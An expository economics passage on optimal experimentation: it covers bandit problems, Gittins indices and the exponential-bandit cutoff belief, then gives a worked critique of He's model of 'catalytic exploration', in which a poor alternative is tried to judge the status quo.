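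Extreme patience can produce rankings that look odd. Chakravorty and Mahajan report a result by Frank Kelly that, as δ approaches 1, the best plan for treatments of this kind is to use the one with the fewest failures and consider successes only to break ties. A sufficiently patient doctor would therefore choose an untried treatment over one with 99 successes and one failure. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, found a similar limit for normal payoffs, where the index approaches the δ-quantile of the player's beliefs about the arm's mean. At δ = 0.999, the player ranks each arm by roughly the value that its mean has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding.

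### The cutoff for a single doubtful option

The index tables show how patience and history affect the ranking, but they come from numerical calculation. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, built a model simple enough to solve by hand. They mainly studied several people learning from one another, but the case of a single tester is also useful.

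The tester divides time between a safe option, which yields s per unit of time, and a risky one. If the risky option is good, it produces successes at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time. These successes are worth an average of g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. If the risky option is bad, it never produces anything, so the first success proves that it is good. Until then, the tester's estimate of the probability that it is good, p, falls at the rate λp(1 − p).

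A short-sighted tester compares only current payoffs, and uses the risky option when pg is at least s, that is, when p is at least s/g. A forward-looking tester also values the chance of a success. Suppose this tester is about to give up and considers using the risky option for one more short interval, dt. That costs (s − pg)dt in forgone payoff. With probability pλdt it brings a success, after which the tester earns g instead of s for ever, a gain with a present value of (g − s)/r, where r is the discount rate. The tester should stop when the cost and the expected gain are equal:

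s − pg = pλ(g − s)/r.

Looking one step ahead is enough here because beliefs only get worse without a success, so if one more interval isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. Writing μ for r/λ and solving for p gives the cutoff belief that Keller and colleagues derive:

p* = μs/((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

The ratio μ is the tester's discount rate, a measure of impatience, divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. If a good option takes two years on average to produce its first success and the discount rate is 5% a year, μ is 0.1. Halving the discount rate has the same effect on the cutoff as doubling the rate of successes, as long as each success is then worth half as much.

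With s = 1 and g = 3, the short-sighted cutoff is 0.333. The forward-looking cutoff is 0.3125 when μ is 10, 0.2 when μ is 1, and 0.043 when μ is 0.1. When μ is 0.1, the tester keeps using the option until its expected payoff falls to 0.13, even though the safe option would pay 1. For small μ, the cutoff is close to μs/(g − s), so halving μ roughly halves the lowest probability worth trying.

Solving the same equation for s instead of p gives the Gittins index of the risky option, pg(μ + 1)/(μ + p). An option with a 30% chance of being good has an expected payoff of 0.9, but at μ = 0.1 its index is 2.48, so the tester should choose it over any safe payoff below 2.48.

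Some trials also cost money to run. If the tester must pay k per unit of time whenever the risky option is in use, then the choice is between s and an option that pays g − k or −k. Adding k to every payoff leaves the choice unchanged and turns it into one between s + k and an option that pays g or nothing. So k enters the formula exactly as s does, and the cutoff is

p* = μ(s + k)/((μ + 1)(g − s − k) + μ(s + k)).

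A tester who pays 0.5 to run the trial and gives up a safe payoff of 1 should behave like one who pays nothing and gives up a safe payoff of 1.5. At μ = 0.1, this cost nearly doubles the cutoff, from 4.3% to 8.3%. If the cost ends with the first success, as a monitoring cost might, the cutoff rises only to 6.5%. If the cost continues and s + k reaches g, even a tester who is certain that the option is good should not try it.

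### How long a trial lasts

A good option goes for a time t without a success with probability e^(−λt), while a bad one always does. The odds that the option is good, p/(1 − p), therefore shrink by the factor e^(−λt). Starting from a belief p₀, a tester who sees no success reaches the cutoff and gives up after a time

T = (1/λ) ln[p₀(1 − p*)/(p*(1 − p₀))].

The following table applies this to an option with a 30% chance of being good, again with s = 1 and g = 3. The option is unpromising because its expected payoff, 0.9, is less than s. Trial lengths are in multiples of 1/λ, the average time a good option takes to produce its first success. The last column gives the payoff per unit of time that would be worth as much as the tester's whole prospect.

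| μ | Cutoff belief | Length of trial without success | Chance of giving up a good option | Value to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3125 | No trial | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.54 | 58% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 2.24 | 11% | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.46 | 1% | 1.56 |

Committing to the risky option for ever would be worth only 0.9, while testing it is worth 1.41 at μ = 0.1. Keller and colleagues call the difference of 0.51 the option value of being able to return to the safe option. Even a tester who learned the truth immediately and for free could get at most 1.6.

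If a good option takes two years on average to succeed and the discount rate is 5%, the trial lasts about four and a half years. A running cost of 0.5 shortens it to just over three. When a good option takes longer to succeed, the tester learns more slowly, but the cutoff also rises. With the same discount rate and g still at 3, a trial lasts about 11 months if a good option succeeds about every ten weeks, and almost 11 years if it takes 20 years on average. If it takes 200 years, the tester never begins. Trials are therefore longest for options that would succeed slowly, but not too slowly to be worth testing.

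### Giving up a good option for ever

At μ = 0.1, a tester following the best plan abandons one good option in nine. The mistake is permanent because the safe option gives no information about the risky one, so the tester's belief stays at the cutoff. Michael Rothschild described this property of optimal learning in a 1974 study of how a monopolist learns what price to charge. Keller and colleagues also find it in their model, where such mistakes become rarer as the tester becomes more patient or the safe payoff falls. They still occur whenever r is above zero.

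The result doesn't depend on having a safe arm. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a proof by Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai that a player following the Gittins index eventually settles on one arm for good, and that with positive probability it is not the best one. This can happen with Katehakis and Derman's numbers. At δ = 0.9, an untried treatment has an index of 0.703, so it is worth trying over an existing treatment known to cure 60% of patients. If it fails on the first patient, its index drops to 0.500 and the doctor goes back to the existing treatment. If the new treatment really cures 80% of patients, there is still a one-in-five chance that it fails on the first and the doctor never uses it again.

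Giving up is still the right decision on the evidence. When testers stop at a cutoff of 4.3%, exactly 4.3% of the options they abandon are good, and the expected gain from finding them doesn't justify more trials. Testers in this model sometimes abandon a good option but never settle on a bad one, because only a success can justify staying with the risky option. Two equally competent people with the same initial beliefs can end up with different options for life just because one had an early success.

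*Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) shows that the same cutoff formula holds if the revealing event is a failure that only bad options produce, such as a dangerous side effect. In that case, the tester grows more confident as time passes without a failure, and so continues a trial until one occurs. The tester therefore never abandons a good option after starting to test it, and misses a good option only if it looked too poor to try.

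### Jobs as arms

Boyan Jovanovic in 1979 and Robert Miller in 1984 applied bandit models to how workers find suitable jobs. Workers learn whether an occupation suits them mostly by doing it. Heckman (2021), in lecture notes titled *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning*, starts with a simpler version in which occupations, or college majors, are Weitzman's boxes and a single try reveals everything. The riskier of two occupations with the same expected net value then again comes first. When learning takes years, the worker's age also matters, because a success is worth more to someone with a long career ahead.

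The exponential model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a safe occupation pays 1, and a risky one pays 3 to the 30% of people who are suited to it and nothing to the rest. Suited people take two years on average to have their first success. A worker with a constant chance of retiring each year should add that chance to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, a young worker who expects 40 more years of work discounts at 7.5%, and an older one who expects five more years discounts at 25%. If no success comes, the older worker should return to the safe occupation after 1.9 years and the young worker after 3.8 years. By then, the young worker's expected pay in the risky occupation is less than a fifth of the safe pay.

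In the model, young workers therefore have the strongest reason to try risky occupations, even those that pay worse on average. The model also suggests that people who have spent a long time in an occupation will rarely leave it, since most of those it didn't suit have already gone. Both conclusions assume that the worker can return to the safe occupation on the same terms. The formula omits any seniority or professional licence the worker would lose by leaving the safe occupation.

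### Testing one option while using another

In a standard bandit problem, the tester learns only about the option in use. But an investor can research shares without owning them, and an employee can look into other jobs without resigning. Lizzeri and colleagues therefore model using an option separately from learning about it. A person uses one option at a time and divides a fixed amount of attention between studying the options. Studying does not itself reduce the person's payoff. At least a share α of the attention must go to the option in use. When α = 1, this is the standard bandit problem, and when α = 0, the person can give all their attention to an option they are not using.

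With one safe option, the person should use the risky one when its chance of being good is at least

(μ + 1 − α)s/((μ + 1)g − αs).

| μ | Cutoff for use at α = 1 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 21% | 33% |

At α = 0 the cutoff is s/g, however patient the person is, because using the risky option doesn't speed up learning, and that is the only reason to use an unpromising option. This affects patient people most, since they were willing to sacrifice more to learn. Instead of using the risky option, they keep studying it while earning the safe payoff.

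Separating study from use helps people of moderate patience most. For the option with a 30% chance of being good, separation raises the value of the tester's prospect from 1.10 to 1.30 when μ is 1. When μ is 10, the rise is only from 1.00 to 1.05, because the person hardly cares about later benefits. When μ is 0.01, the rise is from 1.56 to 1.59, because the person is patient enough for a long trial even without separation.

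Separation also prevents the permanent mistakes Rothschild described. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that whenever α is below 1, the person eventually settles on the best option. This requires someone who stays long enough to benefit. If several people each hold the post briefly, they may all study whatever is useful soonest and never get to an option that takes years to understand.

It also requires study to be free. If studying the risky option costs k per unit of time, it is worthwhile only while pλ(g − s)/r is at least k. The person therefore stops at a cutoff belief of μk/(g − s) and may again miss a good option. For k = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the cutoff is 2.5%, compared with 6.5% for someone who must also give up the safe payoff while studying. The company that kept its supplier during the test is an example of the first case, and the jobseeker who had to postpone a job offer is an example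 of the second.

When every option is doubtful, the person should still use the one with the highest mean, but what to study is a harder question. Consider three options about which good and bad news arrive equally fast:

| Option | Chance of being good | Payoff if good | Mean payoff | Rate of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| C | 50% | 30 | 15 | 2 |

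Someone choosing between A and B should use B and study A. Good news about A would raise the payoff from 40 to 100, an average gain of 6. Bad news about B would mean that B pays nothing, and switching to A, with its mean of 10, would bring an average gain of only 2. Between B and C, the person should use and study B, because even a good C pays less than B's mean, so good news about C would change nothing at first. Between A and C, the person should use and study C, where news comes twice as fast. A is therefore the better option to study when paired with B, B when paired with C, and C when paired with A. No index computed from each option separately could produce that ranking. Lizzeri and colleagues use a cycle of this kind to prove that Gittins' result doesn't carry over. With news of this sort, the choice of what to study also doesn't depend on the discount rate.

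Many tests combine studying an option beforehand with learning from using it. In *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025) model a buyer who can pay to study a new product before choosing between it and a familiar one. A buyer who picks the new product then learns about it more accurately by using it, and can exchange it for the familiar one for a fee. A firm faces the same choice when it considers adopting new AI software that it might later drop. Because buyers can return the product, they study it less beforehand, and they decide earlier if the fee is low. A high fee makes them more inclined to choose the familiar product from the start.

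## Trying a poor alternative to judge what one already has

In most of the problems so far, the tester knew what the status quo was worth and was unsure only about the alternatives. A tester can also be unsure about the status quo, like a company that can't tell whether its supplier's late deliveries are normal in the trade.

Suppose the company's present supplier is equally likely to be worth 50 or 10, and the rival is certain to be worth 20. The present supplier has an expected value of 30, so a company that had to choose today should keep it. Now suppose the company could learn its present supplier's value by placing a trial order with the rival. It could then keep the present supplier if that supplier is worth 50 and switch to the rival otherwise, for an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35. The trial is worth 5, even though the company already knows that the rival is worth only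 20.

Zeyu He (2025), in *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks*, calls this catalytic exploration and gives a model of it.

### What the tester learns

In the model, the status quo pays μ0 + ε. The tester knows μ0 but not ε, which averages zero and represents how well the status quo suits this particular tester. The alternative, which He calls the challenger, pays θ, whose mean μ1 is lower than μ0. Both ε and θ are normally distributed and independent of each other, with standard deviations σ and σθ. A tester who doesn't explore keeps the status quo and gets μ0 on average. One who explores pays c, learns ε and θ exactly, and takes the better option. Exploring is worthwhile if

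δ(E[max(μ0 + ε, θ)] − μ0) ≥ c.

The model assumes that the tester can learn ε only by comparing the status quo with a challenger. Using the status quo, even for years, reveals nothing about ε, whereas in a bandit problem one learns about an option by using it. To defend the assumption, He argues that people judge value against a reference point, and gives the example of someone in a relationship who dates other people to find out how good the relationship is. The assumption is more plausible for a relationship than for a supplier, whose delivery times the company could compare with published figures. A tester who has an easier way to learn ε should use it instead of trying the challenger.

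### Switching value and catalytic value

He divides the value of exploring in two by imagining a challenger that pays exactly μ1:

switching value = E[max(μ0 + ε, θ)] − E[max(μ0 + ε, μ1)]

catalytic value = E[max(μ0 + ε, μ1)] − μ0

Adding the two parts cancels the middle term and leaves the whole value of exploring. Neither part can be negative, because a tester who takes the better of two options can only gain, on average, from more spread in either one.

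The names are a little misleading, since catalytic value also comes from switching. The tester gains only when the status quo turns out to be worse than μ1 and the tester leaves it. The two kinds of value differ in whether the tester switches because the challenger is better than expected or because the status quo is worse.

If the quality gap, Δ = μ0 − μ1, is 5, σ is 10 and σθ is 1, exploring is worth 2.00 before costs, and 1.98 of that is catalytic value. With the same gap, if σ is 1 and σθ is 10, exploring is still worth 2.00, but practically all of it is switching value. The total is the same because it depends only on Δ and the standard deviation of the tester's uncertainty about the difference between the two options, √(σ² + σθ²).

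Unless the tester is sure of one of the options, the split between catalytic and switching value depends on which option one imagines the tester learning about first. Suppose Δ is 10 and both standard deviations are 5. Exploring is then worth 0.25, of which 0.04 is catalytic value and 0.21 is switching value under He's definitions. But the two options are equally uncertain, so a definition that started with the challenger would reverse the figures. Most of the value comes from cases in which the status quo is somewhat disappointing and the challenger somewhat better than expected, and He's definitions count all of these as switching value.

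### The formula

The simplest case is a challenger that the tester knows to be poor, so that σθ is zero and all the value is catalytic. The tester leaves the status quo if ε is below −Δ, and then gains −Δ − ε. Averaging that gain over the normal distribution of ε gives the catalytic value

V = σφ(Δ/σ) − ΔΦ(−Δ/σ).

Here φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The tester therefore switches with probability Φ(−Δ/σ). The first term is the average shortfall, relative to μ0, that it escapes by switching, and the second is what it gives up by taking a challenger worth Δ less than μ0. With Δ = 5 and σ = 10,

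V = 10 × 0.352 − 5 × 0.309 = 1.98.

The tester switches 31% of the time and gains 6.4 on average when it does.

The formula is much older than He's model. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer around 1960. Health economists use it to calculate the value of knowing for certain which of two treatments is better. They apply it to the difference between the treatments, so it doesn't matter which one is uncertain. He's model adds the idea that testing a poor challenger could resolve the uncertainty about the status quo. The catalytic value V is σL(Δ/σ), where L(z) = φ(z) − zΦ(−z) can be looked up in printed tables such as those in *Standard Distributions*.

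Making the challenger one unit better raises V by Φ(−Δ/σ), the chance that the tester ends up with it, which is 0.31 in the example. A long shot's bad outcomes don't affect the value of testing it, but the challenger's ordinary quality matters a great deal in a catalytic test, because the tester falls back on the challenger if the status quo disappoints. If the challenger is so bad that the tester would never switch to it, testing it has no value, however much it reveals about the status quo. This fits the general result in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options beforehand, and less the more strongly they prefer one of them.

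Making the status quo one unit more uncertain raises V by φ(Δ/σ). With a gap of 5, this is 0.24 when σ is 5 and 0.35 when σ is 10, and it approaches 0.40 as σ grows. For a given gap, then, the returns to uncertainty increase towards a limit, although he describes them as diminishing. At this gap, V is close to zero when σ is 1, 0.42 when it is 5, 1.98 when it is 10 and 5.73 when it is 20.

Uncertainty about the status quo grows less than proportionally with the number of features in doubt. If the tester is unsure about n independent features, each with a standard deviation of s, the total uncertainty is σ = s√n. An employee who is equally unsure about pay, prospects, colleagues and workload is therefore twice as uncertain about the job as one who is unsure only about pay.

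### How much doubt justifies a test

When the challenger is known to be poor, the tester should explore if δV ≥ c. The table gives the lowest σ at which this holds for a gap of 5, and the largest gap worth exploring when σ is 10. He's numerical example has μ0 = 10, μ1 = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, so the challenger is half as good as the status quo and a test costs a tenth of the status quo's payoff. The table also shows an approximate threshold from the same paper, c√(2π)/δ.

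| Search cost | δ | Lowest σ worth exploring, gap of 5 | He's approximation | Largest gap worth exploring, σ of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 10.0 | None |

In He's example, the tester should explore if σ is at least 7.4, which is a lot of uncertainty about something with an average payoff of 10. A tester at this threshold would leave the status quo a quarter of the time.

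Cost and patience matter only through the ratio c/δ, so lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same effect as raising the cost by 80%. At δ = 0.9, cutting the cost from 1 to 0.01 lowers the threshold only from 7.4 to 2.3, because a tester with little doubt about the status quo will almost never find it worse than such a poor challenger. A low testing cost therefore doesn't make catalytic exploration worthwhile for people who already know roughly what they have.

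When σ = 10, δ = 0.9 and the test costs 0.5, a tester should accept a gap of up to 12. If μ0 = 10, that includes a challenger that loses 2, because the status quo might be losing more. If the test costs 2 and δ is 0.5, no inferior challenger is worth exploring, because even one exactly as good as the status quo on average would give a V of only 3.99, with a present value just below 2.

All these figures assume that the tester keeps receiving the status quo's payoff during the test. If the tester gets that payoff only after the result arrives, the condition becomes δV ≥ c + (1 − δ)μ0, as it did for the jobseeker with an offer in hand. In He's example, waiting raises the effective cost from 1 to 2 and the threshold from 7.4 to 10.7. At δ = 0.5, the threshold rises from 10.1 to about 36.

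### Why the approximation is too low

He's approximation applies when σ is very large compared with the gap Δ, so that V is close to σ/√(2π) − Δ/2. Dropping Δ/2 and setting δV equal to c gives σ = c√(2π)/δ, which does not depend on the challenger's quality.

In the numerical example, the simple approximation gives σ = 2.8. But a gap of 5 is then 1.8 standard deviations, so σ is not large compared with the gap. At that σ, the test would have a present value of 0.04 and cost 1. A longer expansion in the same paper includes the gap and gives σ = 7.4. As the cost rises, the simple approximation's relative error shrinks but its absolute error grows, and for a gap of 5 it ends up about 6.3 too low.

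The expression c√(2π)/δ is still useful as a lower bound on the threshold, because it is exact for a challenger with no quality gap and a gap can only raise it. A tester whose σ is below this bound therefore has no catalytic reason to explore any inferior challenger, but if σ is above it, the decision still depends on how poor the challenger is.

The paper's simulations don't match its formula either. For a gap of 5, the simulated catalytic values are 0.99 at σ = 10 and 2.49 at σ = 20, while the formula gives 1.98 and 5.73. With the simulated value at σ = 10, a test costing 1 would not be worthwhile, yet 94% of the simulated testers explore at that σ.

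The thresholds also depend on the shape of the uncertainty. For a given σ, heavier tails, meaning more frequent extremes, raise catalytic value only when the gap is large, although he states that they always do. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, raises V from 0.04 to 0.09 for a gap of 10 and a σ of 5, but lowers it from 1.98 to 1.76 for a gap of 5 and a σ of 10. With the standard deviation fixed, more frequent extremes must be balanced by more outcomes near the average, so moderate disappointments become rarer. These account for much of the test's value when the challenger is only slightly worse than the status quo.

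### Noisy trials and when to stop

One trial may give only a rough idea of how good the status quo is. If the trial measures ε with an error whose standard deviation is τ, the formula for V still applies, with σ replaced by σ²/√(σ² + τ²), the standard deviation, calculated before the trial, of the tester's revised estimate. With σ = 10, τ = 5 and a gap of 5, the trial is worth 1.61, compared with 1.98 if it measured ε without error.

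He uses a noisy version of the model to argue that a tester who can choose what to study should learn much more about the status quo than about a poor challenger. The formula doesn't support this as a general rule. The value of exploring depends on the sum of the variances of the two revised estimates, so reducing doubt about either option helps in the same way. The tester should concentrate on the status quo if it is more uncertain or easier to study, but not merely because the challenger is poor. He's proof assumes that catalytic value stays well above zero as the gap between the options grows, but another proof in the paper shows that it approaches zero.

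For a series of noisy trials, He proposes that the tester stop once the uncertainty about ε falls below a fixed threshold, again approximated by c√(2π)/δ. Each trial reduces the standard deviation from σ to στ/√(σ² + τ²), whatever the result, so the tester could work out the number of trials in advance. If σ = 10 and τ = 5, the standard deviation falls to 4.5 after one trial, 3.3 after two and 2.8 after three. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the tester would stop after the third.

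But whether to continue should also depend on what the trials have shown. After one trial, the remaining standard deviation is 4.5 whatever the result. If the result has lowered the tester's estimate of the status quo by 5, the two options look equally good, and another trial has a present value of 1.07, just above its cost, so the tester should continue. If the result has left the estimate unchanged, the gap is still 5, and even a trial that revealed ε perfectly would have a present value of only 0.27, so the tester should stop.

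*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) gives an exact rule for a related problem, which Abraham Wald first studied in 1947. The tester knows how large the difference between two options is but not which is better, and evidence arrives continuously. The best plan is to stop when the odds in favour of either option reach a fixed level. How long that takes depends on the evidence, and the time already spent doesn't affect the decision to stop.

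Further trials also cost more if the tester receives nothing until deciding. In *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026), which compares ways of gathering evidence one observation at a time, the full cost of an observation is then c plus the loss from delaying the final payoff by one period. For a low discount rate r, that loss is about r times the payoff. People who expect the largest payoffs should therefore stop testing soonest, unless a wrong decision would also lose them more.

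### When challengers keep arriving

A tester may get many chances to explore. In He's repeated version, challengers arrive at random at an average rate of λ, the tester discounts the future at rate r, and one exploration reveals ε completely. For simplicity, He ignores switching value.

When a challenger arrives, the tester can explore now and gain V − c, or wait for the next one. Waiting is worth λ(V − c)/(r + λ), the same gain discounted for the delay. The tester should therefore explore now if V is greater than c and never explore if V is less than c, whatever the discount rate r and the arrival rate λ. With c = 1 and a gap of 5, the threshold for σ is 7.1 however patient the tester is.

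Patience has no effect here because V is treated as a single sum, received at the same moment the tester incurs the cost, even though the status quo yields μ0 in every period. If leaving a bad status quo brings a gain in every period, exploring is worth V/r and the condition becomes V ≥ rc. With c = 1 and a gap of 5, the threshold for σ is then 2.9 at a discount rate of 5% and 4.0 at 20%. This version probably suits a job or a supplier better, because a patient tester can benefit from one comparison for many years.

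In either version the tester explores only once, because after that nothing is left to learn about ε. The tester explores again only if the doubt returns, for example when a reorganization changes an employee's job. He also suggests handling repeated exploration by adding a bonus to each arm's Gittins index for what the arm reveals about the status quo. But the proof that the index rule is optimal requires independent arms, and here using one arm changes what the tester believes about another, so the adjusted index is not guaranteed to give the best plan.

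### Risk aversion

So far, the tester has cared only about averages. The paper also considers a risk-averse tester with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−γx), where a higher γ means greater aversion to risk. This tester values the status quo the same as a sure payoff of μ0 − γσ²/2. The paper concludes that risk aversion always makes catalytic exploration more valuable, because the tester can escape a bad status quo.

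This conclusion comes from comparing exploring only with keeping the status quo. A tester who is risk-averse enough would take the challenger without any test, because its payoff is certain, though lower on average. This happens when γσ²/2 exceeds the gap Δ, so with a gap of 5 and a σ of 10, γ must be above 0.1. The table shows the most the tester would pay for the test, ignoring delay.

| γ | Choice without a test | Value of the test | Value if the tester could only keep the status quo |
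|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | Status quo | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 0.1 | Either | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 0.2 | Challenger | 3.57 | 8.57 |
| 0.5 | Challenger | 1.92 | 21.92 |

The value of the test rises with risk aversion up to the turning point and falls after it. At γ = 0.5, the test is worth slightly less than to someone who doesn't mind risk. So a moderately cautious employee has a strong reason to find out how good an uncertain job is, while a very cautious one should skip the test and move to a safe job that pays less.

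*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* proves that the same pattern holds for investments. Greater risk aversion raises the value of perfect information among people who would accept a risky investment untested and lowers it among those who would refuse it. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that, outside special cases, greater risk aversion does not make information more valuable in general.

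Medical tests show why the direction changes. *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* (Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues, 2020) studies patients who may have a disease and can take a treatment that harms the healthy. Without a test, patients go untreated when the disease is rare and take the treatment when it is common. When the disease is rare, the test improves the worst outcome, an untreated illness, which matters most to risk-averse patients. When it is common, the test helps only by sparing the healthy the side effects. This improves the best outcome and so widens the spread of outcomes, which risk-averse patients dislike. A tester who would otherwise keep an uncertain status quo is like the untreated patient, and one who would otherwise move to the safe challenger is like the treated patient.

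Bleichrodt and colleagues also consider a broader measure, which includes the benefit of no longer being at risk. By that measure, a test is always worth more to a more risk-averse patient. He's model leaves this benefit out. A tester who learns that the status quo is good, and keeps it, ends up with what they would have had without the test, minus the cost of exploring.

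## Does comparison explain search that ends in rejection?

Catalytic exploration is He's explanation for why people often look at many jobs, products and partners and reject nearly all of them. On this account, they search mainly to judge what they already have. A company puzzled by late deliveries might well search for that reason, but that doesn't mean the motive explains much of the searching people do. The calculations below use He's assumptions, but most of the calculations are not in the paper.

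### Dividing the value between two doubts

As in the earlier example, the split between catalytic and switching value depends on which doubt one counts first. The total is sL(Δ/s) in either order, where Δ is the quality gap, L is the function used earlier for catalytic value, and s = √(σ² + σθ²). He's definitions count the doubt about the status quo first.

The table gives the result when both standard deviations are 10.

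| Quality gap | Value of exploring | Part due to the first doubt | Part due to the second doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.64 | 3.99 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 1.98 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

At a gap of 5, doubt about the status quo is worth 1.98 in He's order and 1.51 in the reverse order. When the gap is small, either doubt alone is often enough to make switching worthwhile, so the second adds less than the first. When the gap is large, switching is usually worthwhile only if the status quo disappoints and the challenger is surprisingly good, so the second doubt adds most of the value. Averaging the two orders gives each doubt half the total in every row, as expected for two equal doubts.

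If the tester can learn about the two options separately, He's split between catalytic and switching value does have a clear meaning. Catalytic value is the most a tester would pay, ignoring delay, to learn about the status quo alone. Switching value is what learning about the challenger as well would add on average.

But how often people explore and switch doesn't reveal how their doubt is split between the status quo and the challenger. A tester with σ = 10 and no doubt about the challenger explores and switches exactly as often as one with σθ = 10 and no doubt about the status quo. He proposes estimating σ from the share of people who explore and the share of explorers who then switch, but his equations leave out σθ, which amounts to assuming that all the doubt is about the status quo.

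### How often a tester who explores should leave

Catalytic value comes only from leaving the status quo, so it equals the chance of leaving multiplied by the average gain from leaving. The table shows how small the value is when that chance is small, and what it would take to offset a test cost of 1 when δ is 0.9.

| Chance of leaving | Catalytic value | σ needed to repay the test | Quality gap at that σ |
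|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003σ | 328 | 763 |
| 5% | 0.021σ | 53 | 88 |
| 10% | 0.047σ | 23 | 30 |
| 25% | 0.149σ | 7.4 | 5 |

In He's numerical example, the status quo has an average payoff of 10. To justify testing, a tester who expected to leave only 5% of the time would need a standard deviation of 53 and a challenger that was 88 worse on average. With a more reasonable standard deviation of 10, a test with a 5% chance of making the tester leave is worth 0.21, so the search cost must be below that. Glancing at a profile or an advertisement may meet this condition, but a job interview usually doesn't.

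He states that the calibrated model can account for match rates of 1–2% in online dating and for job markets with 50 to 100 applications per position. But with the paper's gap of 5 and cost of 1, even testers who are only just uncertain enough to explore should switch to the alternative a quarter of the time. This rate rises with uncertainty, reaching 40% at σ = 20 and approaching 50% as σ grows without limit. He derives this limit and calls the result "exploration without switching", but testing that leads almost half of testers to switch is an ordinary search for something better.

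The paper's simulations do not fix the calibration. The earlier comparison of the printed values with the formula covered two levels of doubt, and the full set has the same problem.

| σ | Printed catalytic value | Value from the formula | Printed switching rate | Switching rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.417 | 16.1% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 0.991 | 1.98 | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| 15 | 1.733 | 3.81 | 37.1% | 37.0% |
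| 20 | 2.485 | 5.73 | 40.2% | 40.1% |

The switching rates agree, so the error probably lies in the calculation of the values. The printed value falls from 70% of the correct one to 43%, so the error isn't a constant scaling factor. The printed exploration rates are also hard to explain, because all the simulated testers face the same gap, cost and discount factor and should therefore all make the same choice at any given σ. The formula implies that nobody should explore at σ = 5, but the paper reports that 24% do.

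A test that rarely leads to a switch can still be valuable if bad news is rare but severe, which the normal distribution makes almost impossible. Suppose an employee's job has a 98% chance of being worth 12 and a 2% chance of being worth −88 because the employer is about to collapse. Its expected value is 10. If another job is certain to be worth 5, learning whether the employer is about to collapse is worth 0.02 × 93 = 1.86, and the employee stays 98% of the time. This is probably the best case for He's idea, although the search is more like a medical check-up than browsing other jobs. It also requires that looking at the other job would reveal the current employer's troubles.

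### Where to direct attention

As noted earlier, He's advice for poor challengers, which is to concentrate on the status quo, fails because learning about either option helps in the same way. Each unit of variance resolved adds φ(Δ/s)/(2s) to the value of exploring, where s now measures how much the tester expects to learn about the two options together. If the options are equally uncertain and equally costly to study, the tester should divide any given effort equally between them, however poor the challenger is, because in He's model each extra unit of precision about an option resolves less variance than the one before.

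He reaches a different answer because the paper's condition for studying the status quo includes only the effect on catalytic value, although learning about the status quo also raises switching value. If the gap is 10 and the standard deviation of what the tester will learn about each option is 5, raising either standard deviation by one unit adds about 0.104 to the value of exploring. He's condition includes 0.054 of this for the status quo and all of it for the challenger, so taken literally, it would direct attention to the challenger.

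The advice also doesn't hold for very poor challengers. If there is any doubt about the challenger, catalytic value shrinks towards zero faster than switching value does as the gap grows. In the first table above, the share of the total due to the first doubt falls from 71% to 17%.

A better reason to study the status quo, which He mentions but does not model, is that someone who expects to meet many challengers can use what they learn about it in every comparison, while what they learn about one challenger is useful only once.

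### When the poor alternative is the cheapest test

What survives of the theory is fairly simple. A poor alternative is worth trying if it is the cheapest available way to find out how good the status quo is, and if bad news would lead the tester to leave. Suppose the tester could instead study the status quo directly at a cost of d, and that either method would reveal its value exactly. Trying the challenger, at a cost of c, is the better method only if

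c − d ≤ δ × switching value.

With a gap of 5, a σ of 10 and a σθ of 1, the switching value is only 0.02. For an employee in this case, an interview is worth barely more than a salary survey that provides the same information.

The theory is therefore weakest for pay, prices and interest rates, which are fairly easy to look up, although these matter most in several of the markets He discusses.

### What the cited studies found

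He cites work by the economists Ioana Marinescu and Ronald Wolthoff as evidence that people often apply for jobs that pay less than their current ones. The 2015 working-paper version of their study, *Opening the Black Box of the Matching Function*, covers more than 60,000 vacancies on the American job board CareerBuilder in early 2011. They recorded how many people viewed, clicked on and applied for each job, along with the education and experience of some applicants. The variables the paper lists do not include applicants' current pay, job offers or acceptances, so the data cannot show that anyone applied for a job that paid less than their current one, or that anyone turned one down.

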